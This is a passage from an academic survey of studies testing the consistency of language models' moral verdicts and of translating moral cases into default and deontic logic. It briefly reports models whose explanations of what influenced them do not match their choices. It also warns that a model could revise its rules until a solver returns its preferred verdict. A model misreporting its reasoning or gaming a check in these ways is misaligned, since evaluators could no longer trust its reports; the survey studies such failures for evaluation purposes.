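Every change in the dataset was also meant to push verdicts in the same direction. None gives a further reason to follow the rule, and none is irrelevant like the blue cover. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge this omission. Without such controls, some of the shift could have occurred simply because the description was edited or made longer. Length is unlikely to explain the relationship shifts, since those versions average only about a word and a half longer, but the emotional versions add about 12 words to a description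 of 36.

Sauter and Schirmer also found a way to control how much a model's verdicts shift. For each type of contextual change, they compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B on the original and changed dilemmas, and averaged the differences into a single direction. Adding this direction to the model's activity as it read a dilemma made its verdicts shift further, and subtracting it eliminated or reversed the shift. Scores on general benchmarks fell by one to three percentage points. Because the method adjusts the response to a whole type of context, turning down the response to emotion might stop a model from being swayed by screams that add nothing relevant, but could also make it overlook suffering that should count.

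### Evidence that arrives over several turns

All of these studies show the model the facts at once, whereas *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reveals them gradually. The moral part of the benchmark uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers split each post into segments and, as each segment arrived, measured the probability a model gave to the poster being at fault. They used the verdict with the most votes on the forum as the reference.

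The conflict is already over, so each segment should change what the model believes about a fixed case. Reading a segment is like learning that Sam stole the book, rather than like Sam extending the deadline, which would change the case itself.

They delivered the evidence in two ways. In one, the tested model received the segments directly, with neutral acknowledgements between them. In the other, a second model played the poster and revealed the same information in conversation, while the tested model replied as an adviser. The seven tested models were open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so none was recent.

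When giving advice, the models assigned a lower probability to the poster being at fault. The gap was widest early on, when the posts gave mostly background. It narrowed for larger models as more direct evidence about responsibility arrived, but smaller models tended to keep favouring the poster. By the end, giving advice made models less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when the poster was not. These effects roughly cancelled out for most models, so overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias. Only Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B became clearly less accurate overall. The poster's tone, whether neutral, apologetic or defensive, did not significantly affect the final verdict.

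The models' own replies may help explain the gap. In one case where the forum blamed the poster, the smallest Llama model answered an apology by reassuring the poster that they had done nothing wrong. That reply stayed in the conversation, so it was part of the input for each later verdict. A test that adds facts about Sam's book one at a time could have the same problem if the model reassures you before it is told that you kept the book without excuse.

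Voters on the forum judged the whole post, so their verdicts are a limited standard for what a model should have believed halfway through. If the evidence against the poster comes mainly at the end, as it often did in these posts, a model that sides with the poster at first may be responding correctly to what it has read. Samanta and colleagues could calculate the ideal belief after every step in their tasks about coin flips and film ratings, but they had no such calculation for the moral cases. Comparing the two ways of delivering the evidence avoids this problem, because the facts are the same in both.

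## Moral verdicts that change when nothing relevant has changed

Sauter and Schirmer edited dilemmas in ways that might matter morally. Other researchers make edits that they think should not matter, such as changing the weather or asking the same question in another form, and models' verdicts often change anyway. Some of these edits do matter, so we have to check each one before we count a changed verdict as an error.

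### When a fact should change nothing

The blue cover of Sam's book makes no difference in default logic because no rule mentions it. In Horty's logic, whether a rule is triggered, conflicted or defeated depends on what the facts and the conclusions of the chosen rules entail. If a new fact is consistent and shares no vocabulary with the existing facts, rules and priorities, adding it lets us derive nothing new in the old vocabulary. Each scenario then has the same binding rules as before, so the same scenarios are proper and the verdict does not change.

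Whether an edit is irrelevant therefore depends on the theory. Calling it irrelevant means claiming that no acceptable rule refers to what the edit changed. That claim is safe for the colour of a cover, but much less safe for a narrator's remorse or history of similar behaviour.

### Eleven edits to everyday dilemmas

van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users judge one another's conflicts. They made eleven edited versions of each post and collected 129,156 verdicts on them from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. None of these models is current any more. A verdict could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

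Small surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Adding a persuasive line flipped 10.8%, and changing how the narrator's viewpoint appears flipped 24.3%. Of the flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was judged at fault.

For comparison, when the models judged the unedited post three times, their three verdicts disagreed between 3.9% of the time (GPT-4.1) and 13.4% (DeepSeek V3). van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits had little effect beyond noise. But these figures are too high to compare with the flip rates, which should be compared with how often a new run on the unedited post would differ from the majority of three. If a model's answers to a post split between two verdicts, that happens only between a third and two-thirds as often as three runs disagree. The rate for GPT-4.1 would then be at most 2.6%, well below its 7.3% flip rate for surface edits. For DeepSeek V3 it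 would be between 4.5% and 8.9%, and its flip rate was 8.2%. So the surface edits probably affected GPT-4.1 slightly, but we can't tell whether they affected DeepSeek V3.

The effect of viewpoint is too large to be noise on either measure. Verdicts also flipped much more often when the original verdict blamed everyone or no one than when it blamed only the other party. Flips were also much more common when the model had been inconsistent about the unedited post.

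### Which of the edits are irrelevant

| Edit | Flips | Could an acceptable rule make it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | 6.9% | Hardly ever |
| Remove a background sentence | 7.9% | Sometimes |
| Add a stray fact, such as the weather | 8.1% | Hardly ever |
| Friends say the narrator was right | 9.1% | If their opinion is a reason |
| Narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% | Perhaps, as an admission |
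| The other person has done this before | 10.6% | Yes |
| Narrator claims to have done nothing wrong | 11.0% | Not alone, but the edit can delete remorse |
| Friends say the narrator overreacted | 11.6% | If their opinion is a reason |
| Narrator admits a pattern of such behaviour | 12.1% | Yes |
| Remove the forum's language | 21.3% | No, but the question changed too |
| Retell the story in the third person | 27.3% | Perhaps, and the question changed too |

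Even some of the surface edits may have changed something relevant. One removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. When two reviewers checked 100 edited posts, one reported unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8, and they agreed on which posts had such changes no more often than chance would predict.

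Admitting a pattern of behavior is the clearest case of an edit that adds evidence. In one post, a woman rejected her husband's choice of gift, and the edit added that she had reacted this way before when her expectations weren't perfectly met. That supports the view that the fault lay with her expectations and not with the gift. If you return Sam's book late and mention that you have done so three times before, you broke the same duty as anyone who returns a book late, but you have less of an excuse. A test could ask separately whether you broke a duty and how much you are to blame. Mentioning the earlier times should change only the second answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that some of the verdict changes in this group may be reasonable.

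Claiming innocence can make a model blame the narrator. One narrator had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. The edit replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him, though he had done the same thing in both versions. We could write a rule against being so sure of yourself, but it would apply to how he told the story, not to what he said to his girlfriend about the tea. Across all the posts, claims of innocence raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, so the models were not simply agreeing with whoever was speaking.

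It is harder to classify retelling a story in the third person as a relevant or irrelevant change, because a first-person account comes from an interested party. A rule about shouting applies directly to "her partner shouted", but it applies to "the narrator says that her partner shouted" only if we also have a rule for trusting narrators. A careful reader might therefore give different verdicts on the two versions.

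That cannot explain the 21.3% for removing the forum's language, because those posts were already in the first person. But the question had changed from whether the narrator was "the asshole" to whether the narrator was at fault, with new labels for the answers. Someone can be a little at fault without being an asshole. Most of the apparent sensitivity to viewpoint may therefore come from the change in the question.

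### Asking for the verdict in another way

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the prompt on purpose. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on 100 unedited posts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that the model receives before the user's, changed 22.5%. On a larger sample of 1,200 texts, most of them edited, any two of these structured ways of asking agreed only 67.6% of the time.

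GPT-4.1 was the most repeatable of the four models when the prompt stayed the same, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that gives consistent verdicts on one prompt may therefore still change them when the prompt changes.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way of asking matters more than anything they changed in the stories. The comparison is not quite fair, because they chose the posts for this experiment so that GPT-4.1's four kinds of verdict were equally common. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those are the most stable.

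When the prompt contained only the post, 55% of verdicts changed, and the share of answers blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. I would not call this incoherence, because nobody had asked the models for a verdict and many just gave advice. Another model also had to classify their replies, and it matched human annotators only about half the time.

Newer models still have problems with the form of a question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The basic method is to ask a question in both directions. Suppose we ask a model whether it approves of your returning Sam's book, and in a separate session whether it opposes it. Let p₊ be the probability that it favours returning the book when "yes" expresses that view, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

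stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋.

If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.3, the stance is 0.2, which is only slightly in favour, and the pull towards "yes" is 0.6. A tester who asked only the first question would conclude that the model was strongly in favour.

A pull like this may come from a bias toward the word "yes" or the option printed first, or from a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these by also swapping the order of the options and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a pull of −0.91, nearly the largest possible. Of this, −0.70 came from a bias toward the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias toward the option printed last. With neutral labels, its tendency to reject what the question proposed disappeared. Answering "no" to both questions can be consistent, since one might neither approve of nor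 oppose an act that is merely permitted. But if that were Sonnet 4.5's view, it should have kept rejecting both proposals when the labels changed.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no pull on the yes/no questions, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming the question. It leaned towards approving when asked whether it approved and towards opposing when asked whether it opposed. A test that only balanced "yes" against "no" would have missed this. All 23 configurations that Huang tested had at least one measurable bias of these kinds, although for Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting they were all small.

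A practical remedy is to ask for the verdict in other ways. Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales and state a decision in their own words, which a second model transcribed. The two measures agreed well, with a median correlation of 0.87. So the models do have fairly stable stances on these dilemmas, but their answers to a single yes/no question can misrepresent those stances.

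### Emotional distractors

Most people would agree that a bad smell this morning has no bearing on whether you should help an injured stranger this afternoon. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put distractors of this kind before moral questions. They collected 30 texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. The texts described such things as a picnic, someone getting ready for work and a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family because those could excuse a person from ordinary duties, which in our terms means that an acceptable rule might mention them.

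Unpleasant texts made models more likely to choose an action that breaks a moral rule, even where the right choice was obvious. The largest effect was in Llama 3.2 3B, whose probability of following the rule fell by more than 30 percentage points. Most of that fall came from adding a story, whatever its emotional content, because the largest drop in any model compared with a neutral text was a little over 10 points. The images had much weaker effects, of less than two points.

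The result also depends heavily on the model. Shaw and colleagues tested four models, three of which were small, with three or four billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no significant effect on two of the three sets of questions. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger for two of the small ones.

One cause may be that the models were predicting what the user would do rather than judging what the user ought to do. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-4B considered whether an earlier experience had put the user in a bad mood, and what someone in that mood would be likely to do. Mood is relevant only to the prediction, so a test should make clear which of the two tasks the model is being given.

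Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that sceptical results like this one overstate models' weakness. When they asked models to list the considerations a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, leading models included 84% to 89% of those philosophers had listed. This is good evidence that models can identify relevant facts, but weaker evidence that they ignore irrelevant ones, because Llama 3.2 3B, the model that the distractors affected most, still included 81%.

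### When someone disagrees

Suppose Ann tells you that you needn't return Sam's book. A default theory records the fact that Ann said so. Nothing follows from that fact unless the theory has a rule that makes Ann's opinion a reason, and that rule also needs a place in the ranking. If Ann had said that Sam stole the book, an ordinary rule about trusting witnesses would be enough, because she would be reporting a fact you might not know. Her opinion about your duty is a weaker reason when she has no more facts than you do.

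Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested how eight models responded to several kinds of disagreement on 78 dilemmas. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). In one experiment, the prompt included an answer that the model had not preferred and said whose it was, but gave no argument for it. GPT-4o switched to that answer 91% of the time when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. It is hard to justify this difference. A model that already has all the facts gains no further reason from an earlier verdict based on those same facts, and here the earlier verdict was invented. Newer models were much less susceptible. For GPT-5.4, the difference between its own supposed answer and another AI's was only five percentage points.

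In another experiment, the prompt included an argument for a position at a chosen distance from the model's own. Arguments for positions one or two points away moved models 30% to 50% of the way there, while arguments for positions four or more points away moved them only 7% to 24% of the way. Wang and Koch interpret this as resistance to distant views and showed that differences in argument quality don't explain it. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and moved more readily toward distant positions.

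Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. An argument that always moves a model by one point closes half of a two-point gap but only a quarter of a four-point gap. The falling percentages could therefore come from arguments that have about the same effect at any distance, which would be reasonable. In a default theory, an argument's effect depends on whether it supplies a reason and where that reason ranks, not on how far its conclusion is from the reasoner's current view.

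Wang and Koch also had a model discuss each dilemma with three copies of itself, which argued for assigned positions. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 7B became less confident with each additional copy that disagreed. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max kept their confidence when two copies disagreed and one agreed, and lost some only when all three disagreed. Wang and Koch write that headcount is not evidence. I think that is too strong, since several independent witnesses can be better than one, but copies of one model are hardly independent.

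Models may also follow good and bad advice equally. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine older models that experts or a majority favoured a certain answer. On factual questions, the models corrected wrong answers more readily than they abandoned right ones, by an average ratio of 1.58. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04. However, before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would give. If a model's verdicts are unrelated to the answer key, we should expect a ratio near 1, because the model can't selectively resist advice that contradicts the key. The experiment shows that bare appeals to authority change verdicts, but it can't show that models are unable to distinguish good moral advice from bad.

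A model may also be easier to persuade when its reasoning switches between ethical theories. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason in four steps and recorded which ethical theory dominated each step. Fewer than 18% of these sequences kept to a single theory. The researchers then tried to persuade Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to change their answers. The models did so in 88.3% of attempts when their reasoning had switched between theories, compared with 68.3% when it had kept to one.

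This rests on only 40 sequences, each with three attempts at persuasion, and a partly modified position counted as giving way. Nearly all gave way to appeals to authority, whether or not they switched theories. The difference was clearest for arguments that redescribed the case in terms of consequences, where 80% of the sequences that switched gave way, compared with 40% of those that didn't. Such an argument may contain a real reason, so giving way isn't always a mistake. Switching isn't itself a fault either, since making models use one theory throughout lowered their accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4% in a separate experiment.

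### Which failures recur

The most persistent failure is that verdicts change with the form of the question. This happens in models from both early 2025 and mid-2026, but the direction of the change varies by model. On the yes/no questions, for example, Google's models favoured the option printed first, while the Claude models with a sizable preference favoured the one printed last, so a correction that works for one model could make another worse.

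Recent models seem much less sensitive to how a case is worded. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five of them ten dilemmas, each in two wordings. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten. The strongest models were similarly steady when the order of rules changed in abstract logic problems. With only ten pairs, though, Madur's test could easily miss a flip rate of 5%.

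Madur mainly tested whether thinking before answering changes a model's verdict. Of 100 scenarios, the verdict changed in 1 each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 for GPT-5.5, 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 for Qwen3.5-397B. Some of these changes are probably noise, because repeated runs with the same thinking setting disagreed on up to seven scenarios. The average amount of thinking also ranged from 33 tokens (word fragments) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

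Thinking did make three of the five models more consistent when Madur changed only a person's demographic details. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, gave differing verdicts on three of ten such cases without thinking and on one with it. Here too, whether a changed verdict is incoherent depends on which detail changed. Race should trigger no rule, but the details also included age, occupation and criminal history, and an acceptable rule could mention any of those in some cases.

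Thinking helped less elsewhere. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the older models, it raised the share of posts that received the same verdict under all three structured prompts only from 67.8% to 69.2%. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* reports that reasoning weakened the influence of users' preferences and emotional appeals but strengthened the influence of worked examples in the prompt. Some cues also pushed models in the opposite direction to the one intended, and in 78% of the significant cases of this kind, the models' accounts of what had influenced them did not match their choices. Removing an irrelevant fact and asking for the verdict again is therefore a better way to test whether the fact affected the verdict than asking the model whether it did.

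Making a model's verdicts more consistent does not necessarily make them better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), swapping the order of the options flipped 14.3% of a model's verdicts before training and 6.6% after. But when the model was given each side's account of a conflict, it sided with both narrators in 45.3% of conflicts before training and 44.0% after. Without any training, putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt reduced flips to 2.1% and siding with both narrators to 26.8%. Four random examples reduced flips to 4.3%, but the model then sided with both narrators in 48.8% of conflicts.

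## Translating moral cases into logic

So far a person has written the rules first and then turned them into prompts. A language model can instead translate a description of a case, or its own explanation of a verdict, into facts and rules. A solver then works out what follows from them. This could supply reference verdicts for cases that nobody has formalised and show whether a model's stated reasons support its verdict.

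The solver guarantees only the step from the formal rules to the verdict. If the model leaves the drowning child out of the formal rules, the solver will correctly derive from them that you ought to return the book.

### From a description to a verdict

Suppose the description reads: "You promised to return Sam's book today. On the way you see a child drowning in the canal, and nobody else is about. By the time she is safe, Sam will have left for the airport." To put this into defeasible deontic logic, a model has to

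1. choose names for the facts and acts, such as *promise*, *drowning* and *return*;
2. list the facts that hold, including *clash*, which means that you cannot do both;
3. write the rules;
4. say which rules are superior to which.

The solver then applies the proof conditions. The table uses the earlier Promise, Rescue and Clash rules to show what happens if the model gets a step wrong.

| Error | What the model writes | Duties the solver derives |
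|---|---|---|
| None | All three rules, with Clash superior to Promise | Save the child; don't return the book |
| Implied fact left out | No *clash*, because the description never states it outright | Save the child; return the book |
| One concept with two names | *drowning* in the facts, *childInDanger* in the rules | Return the book |
| Wrong priority | Promise superior to Clash | Save the child; return the book |

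The missing fact and the wrong priority lead to the same duties, so we can't tell from the verdict which error the model made. We would have to check whether the Clash rule applied.

Another error is to write an exception as a conflict, which can leave the verdict on the book unchanged. Suppose a lifeguard reaches the child first. That should only remove your duty to rescue her, which is why we used a defeater. A model might write that if a lifeguard is there, you ought not to rescue the child, and rank this above the Rescue rule. The solver still correctly derives that you ought to return the book, but it also derives that rescuing the child would be wrong. A test that checks only the verdict on the book would miss this.

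Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, use the term "verdict-preserving unfaithfulness" for cases where a translation gives the same solver verdict as a reference translation but is not logically equivalent to it. They found this in 260 of the 950 language-model translations in their main test set.

A prompt can also encourage false conflicts. The prompt in *Consistency Is Not Validity* instructs a model to write the two duties in a dilemma as mutually exclusive where possible, for example by having one require an act that the other forbids. If a model wrote returning the book and rescuing the child as opposites, the duties would conflict in the logic even when there was time for both.

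### Rules from legal text

The most direct evidence about translation into defeasible deontic logic comes from law. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had eight models translate 22 passages of an Australian code on how telecommunications companies handle complaints. They scored the output on six questions:

- Do the rules cover everything in the passage?
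- Is each rule well formed?
- Does it mean what the text means?
- Does it use obligation, prohibition and permission correctly?
- Are its premises right?
- Are its names clear and consistent?

They also compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. The best results came from GPT-4o after fine-tuning (further training) on 44 other passages. It wrote 45 rules, and 36 of them matched an expert rule in both premises and conclusion, which is 80% of its own rules and 69% of the experts'. OpenAI's o3 also matched 36 without fine-tuning, but it wrote 57 rules.

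In this comparison, the models never confused obligations, prohibitions and permissions. They had more trouble with premises and names. The experts always wrote *resolvable15Days*, but models wrote *resolveIn15Days* in one passage and *resolvedBy15Days* in another, which a solver treats as unrelated facts. When Horner and colleagues listed the earlier names in the prompt, models reused them more often, but in places where they didn't belong.

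One passage allows a company to close a complaint only if the consumer agrees or the company has complied with certain other clauses. One translation of this passage included all the permissions but omitted the general prohibition on closing complaints. The permissions then had nothing to override, and closing any complaint was weakly permitted because no rule prohibited it. Models also introduced a fact meaning "clause (c) has been complied with", but no other rule could establish it, so the permission that depended on it could never apply.

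This study has two gaps that matter for moral cases. Horner and colleagues left out the superiority relation because their text rarely needed it, but the verdict on the drowning child depends on it. They also scored the rules without deriving verdicts from them, so we don't know how often errors in the rules would have changed a verdict.

The 80% figure may also be too harsh, because the comparison counted a correct rule as an error if the experts had omitted it. Both figures depend on which experts wrote the rules, since experts often disagree. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into rules. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on a common set of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%.

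### Repairing a program from the solver's output

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) let models correct their own translations. Their system, LLM+ASP, uses answer set programming, a language in which a rule can depend on the absence of a proof. For example, you ought to return the book if you promised to and nothing proves that you are excused. A program can have several answer sets, which correspond to extensions in default logic.

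The model writes a program and a solver runs it. The model reads the output and either approves it or rewrites the program, up to ten times. Ishay and Lee tested five models, none of them current, on six benchmarks, mostly puzzles and default reasoning. The models averaged 51.3% when they answered directly, 54.6% when they wrote a program without revising it, and 78.0% with revisions.

On questions about multiple extensions, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 90.5% when a conclusion had to hold in every extension, and from 52.9% to 81.0% when one extension was enough. Overall accuracy on BoardgameQA fell slightly, from 84.7% to 82.4%. Ishay and Lee suggest that models can already settle the benchmark's conflicts by following the stated priorities, though the models may also have seen the benchmark in training.

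The choice of logical language strongly affected accuracy. When the system used a solver for ordinary monotonic logic, its accuracy on questions about extensions fell to about 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. It answered "unknown" to most of the "every extension" questions because that logic has no direct way to presume that an exception is absent.

Revision mostly fixed programs that would not run. On three sets of puzzles, it reduced syntax errors from 360 to 18, but the number of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer rose from 117 to 127, probably because some programs with syntax errors also had other mistakes. The model also has to judge whether its program is right, and 5% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro approved were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3.

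I think letting a model revise its rules after seeing the solver's output is risky in a moral test. In a puzzle, the model can check the output against the clues, but in a moral case it may have only its own initial verdict to check against. It could then keep editing the rules until the solver returns that verdict, which would make the agreement worthless as evidence. A tester could let the model repair programs that fail to run, but allow no changes to the rules once it has seen a verdict.

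### Changing the logic

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, varied the logic while keeping the procedure the same. They wrote or adapted 103 short cases, each with premises, a conclusion and an explanation connecting them. A model translates all three into logic, and a theorem prover tries to derive the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

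First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has no built-in notion of duty. KD adds obligation and permission, and guarantees that whatever is obligatory is permitted. The other two logics also have conditional duties. DDLE ranks possible worlds from best to worst, and DDL_CJ separates what you ideally ought to do from what you ought to do once you have violated a duty. The table shows the percentage of cases that ended in a proof, with DeepSeek-V1 first and GPT-4o second.

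| Logic | Bioethics (47 cases) | Common sense (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 15 / 13 | 90 / 80 |
| KD | 68 / 77 | 70 / 50 |
| DDLE | 53 / 38 | 70 / 60 |
| DDL_CJ | 66 / 83 | 40 / 50 |

The logics with duties did far better on bioethics. First-order logic did best on common sense, though on only ten cases. The bioethics results don't show whether KD or DDL_CJ is better, since KD was ahead by one case with DeepSeek and behind by three with GPT-4o.

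A proof here doesn't mean that the verdict is right, because the conclusion is given in advance and the model may rewrite the explanation until the conclusion follows. In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. The original explanation is an example of undercutting defeat: the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but it doesn't count because the patient isn't competent.

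Only DDL_CJ led to a proof, and it did so after GPT-4o had added that the duty to promote wellbeing "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous. In the formal version, this became a duty to treat whenever a refusal is not autonomous. The verdict is as expected, but it now depends on this new rule. If we added that the treatment doesn't work, the rule would still support giving it, whereas the original explanation would not.

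Horty's logic could represent the undercut directly, by excluding the refusal as a reason. Farjami and colleagues did not test any default logic, so their results don't show whether models would translate such cases better with one.

### When the solver and the model disagree

Suppose a model says you should save the child, but the solver derives from the model's own translation that you ought to return the book. The model may have reasoned badly from its rules or mistranslated the case, or the logic may not suit the case, as Horty's logic does not suit violated obligations. A tester can distinguish these possibilities in three steps.

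1. Have a person who has seen neither verdict translate the same case, and run the solver on that version. If the result changes, the two translations differ in a way that matters, and comparing them should show where.
2. If the result stays the same, give the model the formal rules and ask what follows from them. If its answer differs from the solver's, the model is misapplying the rules.
3. If its answer matches, express the same rules in another suitable logic. If the solver's verdict changes, the disagreement depends on the logic. If it doesn't, the model's original verdict probably came from something other than these rules.

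The first step has a precedent in tax law. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) includes statutes and cases that people translated into logic, and a solver using these translations answers every case correctly. The logic is therefore adequate for those cases, and a model that fails on them must fail for another reason.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison like the second step, using confidentiality agreements. Five models translated a clause and a claim about it into first-order logic, then reported whether the claim followed. A solver checked the same translations. All five models were more accurate than the solver. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the solver.

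A model cannot do better than a correct solver at working out what follows from the same formulas, so many of the models' answers must have drawn on something not in the formulas. Models often reported a definite result when the solver found that nothing followed. The rate ranged from 15% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid translations lowers Qwen's rate to 29%.

Sometimes a conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that any reader would make. One contract clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". A reader would take this to forbid any purpose not stated in the agreement, which follows only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 71 claims that had been labelled as following from the contract no longer did. Descriptions of moral cases have the same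 gaps. Few descriptions of a drowning child mention that you can swim, so a solver may find no duty to rescue only because nobody has added that fact.

Translating a model's explanation into logic can also hide flaws in its reasoning. Suppose a model says that you needn't return the book because its cover is blue. A translator might add a premise that makes this argument valid, and the solver would then classify as valid an argument that the model never gave. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction.

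Translation can also create contradictions. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, translated three small models' moral answers into modal logic and reported contradictions in up to 78% of pairs (seven of nine, all about lying to a mother with dementia). In their worked example, whether the lie is right depends on motives and consequences in one answer, and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. These answers are compatible in English, but the translation turns each "depends on" into "if and only if", and Nokhiz and colleagues count the result as a conflict, even though both formulas can be true together.

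Human translation is slow, so researchers have looked for automatic checks. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes translating a text into logic, back into English and into logic again, then testing whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This can catch a translation that changes the meaning, but it can easily miss an omission. If the first formal version leaves out *clash*, the English version and the second formal version will probably lack it too.

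A better check is to compare two translations on many cases. For Sam's book, we could run the model's rules and a person's rules on all 48 combinations of facts and compare the results for every duty, including the duty to rescue. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a similar method for European law, in which a solver searches for inputs on which models' translations disagree. It also mentions two readings of Italy's electoral law that produce different lists of elected deputies from the 2022 data, and only one list matches the official outcome. Moral cases have no official outcome, so if two careful people translate a description differently, the tester should reword the description until they agree or leave the case out.

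## Whether ranked rules can capture moral judgement

All of these methods assume that someone can write down general moral rules and rank them. Jonathan Dancy argues that moral judgement doesn't depend on general rules, a view called particularism. His argument starts from holism, the claim that a fact that is a reason for an act in one case can be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. For example, the fact that you would enjoy something is normally a reason to do it, but not if the enjoyment would be sadistic.

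### Horty's reply to particularism

Horty replied that this conclusion does not follow. In his logic, a fact is a reason if it is the premise of a triggered default rule. The base case and case (c) have the same rules, but your promise is a reason only in the first, because in case (c) the theft rule switches off the promise rule. Holism is therefore true of a theory made up entirely of general rules.

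We can also represent a reason that counts for an act in one case and against it in another. One rule supports enjoyable acts, a second switches that rule off if the enjoyment is sadistic, and a third opposes sadistic enjoyment. A particularist could object that the reason against the act is that the enjoyment is sadistic, not the enjoyment itself. But the first two rules are enough for holism, which only requires that a reason can stop counting. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, also reject the inference from holism to particularism.

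Horty's reply shows that holism and general rules are consistent, which takes only one small example. It doesn't show that a usable, finite set of rules would give the right verdict in every case. Dancy holds that there is "no limit to the number of properties which can on occasion be important". The philosopher Margaret Little suggests that even the colour of a shoelace or the day of the week could matter in some circumstances. Horty's logic makes exceptions easier to add, because each one can be a separate rule that leaves the old rules unchanged, but the list of exceptions may still never end.

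Some odd facts need no new rule. If you promised to return the blue copy, the colour of Sam's book matters, but the promise rule already covers that. As McKeever and Ridge point out, a utilitarian can likewise accept that shoelace colour sometimes matters through its consequences. The disagreement is about whether such facts can also matter when no familiar rule explains why. If they can, a theory that handles the 48 combinations of facts about Sam's book may give the wrong verdict once we add a fact nobody thought of.

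### What a default rule presumes

Particularists hold that almost anything can be a reason, which seems to leave pain no more closely connected with wrongness than shoelace colour is. Dancy answers that some reasons, which philosophers call default reasons, "arrive switched on". Pain is one of these, so it counts against an act unless something switches it off. Shoelace colour counts only when something else about the situation makes it relevant.

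McKeever and Ridge argue that this distinction disappears if it is about the reasons themselves. Suppose pain counts against an act unless it is part of some achievement or is a deserved punishment, either of which switches the reason off. We could equally say that pain counts only if it is neither of these, and that this further fact switches the reason on. Any reason that something can switch off therefore also needs something to switch it on.

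Default logic distinguishes the two descriptions only when a case omits a relevant fact. If a case doesn't say whether Sam stole the book, a version of the promise rule that requires us to establish that he didn't will not apply, but a version that applies unless we learn that he did still will.

| What the description says about theft | Rule that requires "no theft" | Rule with theft as an exception |
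|---|---|---|
| Sam stole the book | No duty to return it | No duty to return it |
| Sam did not steal it | Duty to return it | Duty to return it |
| Nothing | No duty to return it | Duty to return it |

The two versions agree about every complete description, so they do not disagree about what makes an act right. They differ in what we may presume when a description leaves out a detail, which matters for moral questions only a few lines long.

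What we may presume depends partly on what the world is like. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, imagines a Nasty World where people are so deceitful and coercive that promises are normally made because of trickery or force. A promise there still gives you a reason to keep it if nobody tricked or forced you into making it, but you couldn't assume you have that reason just because you promised.

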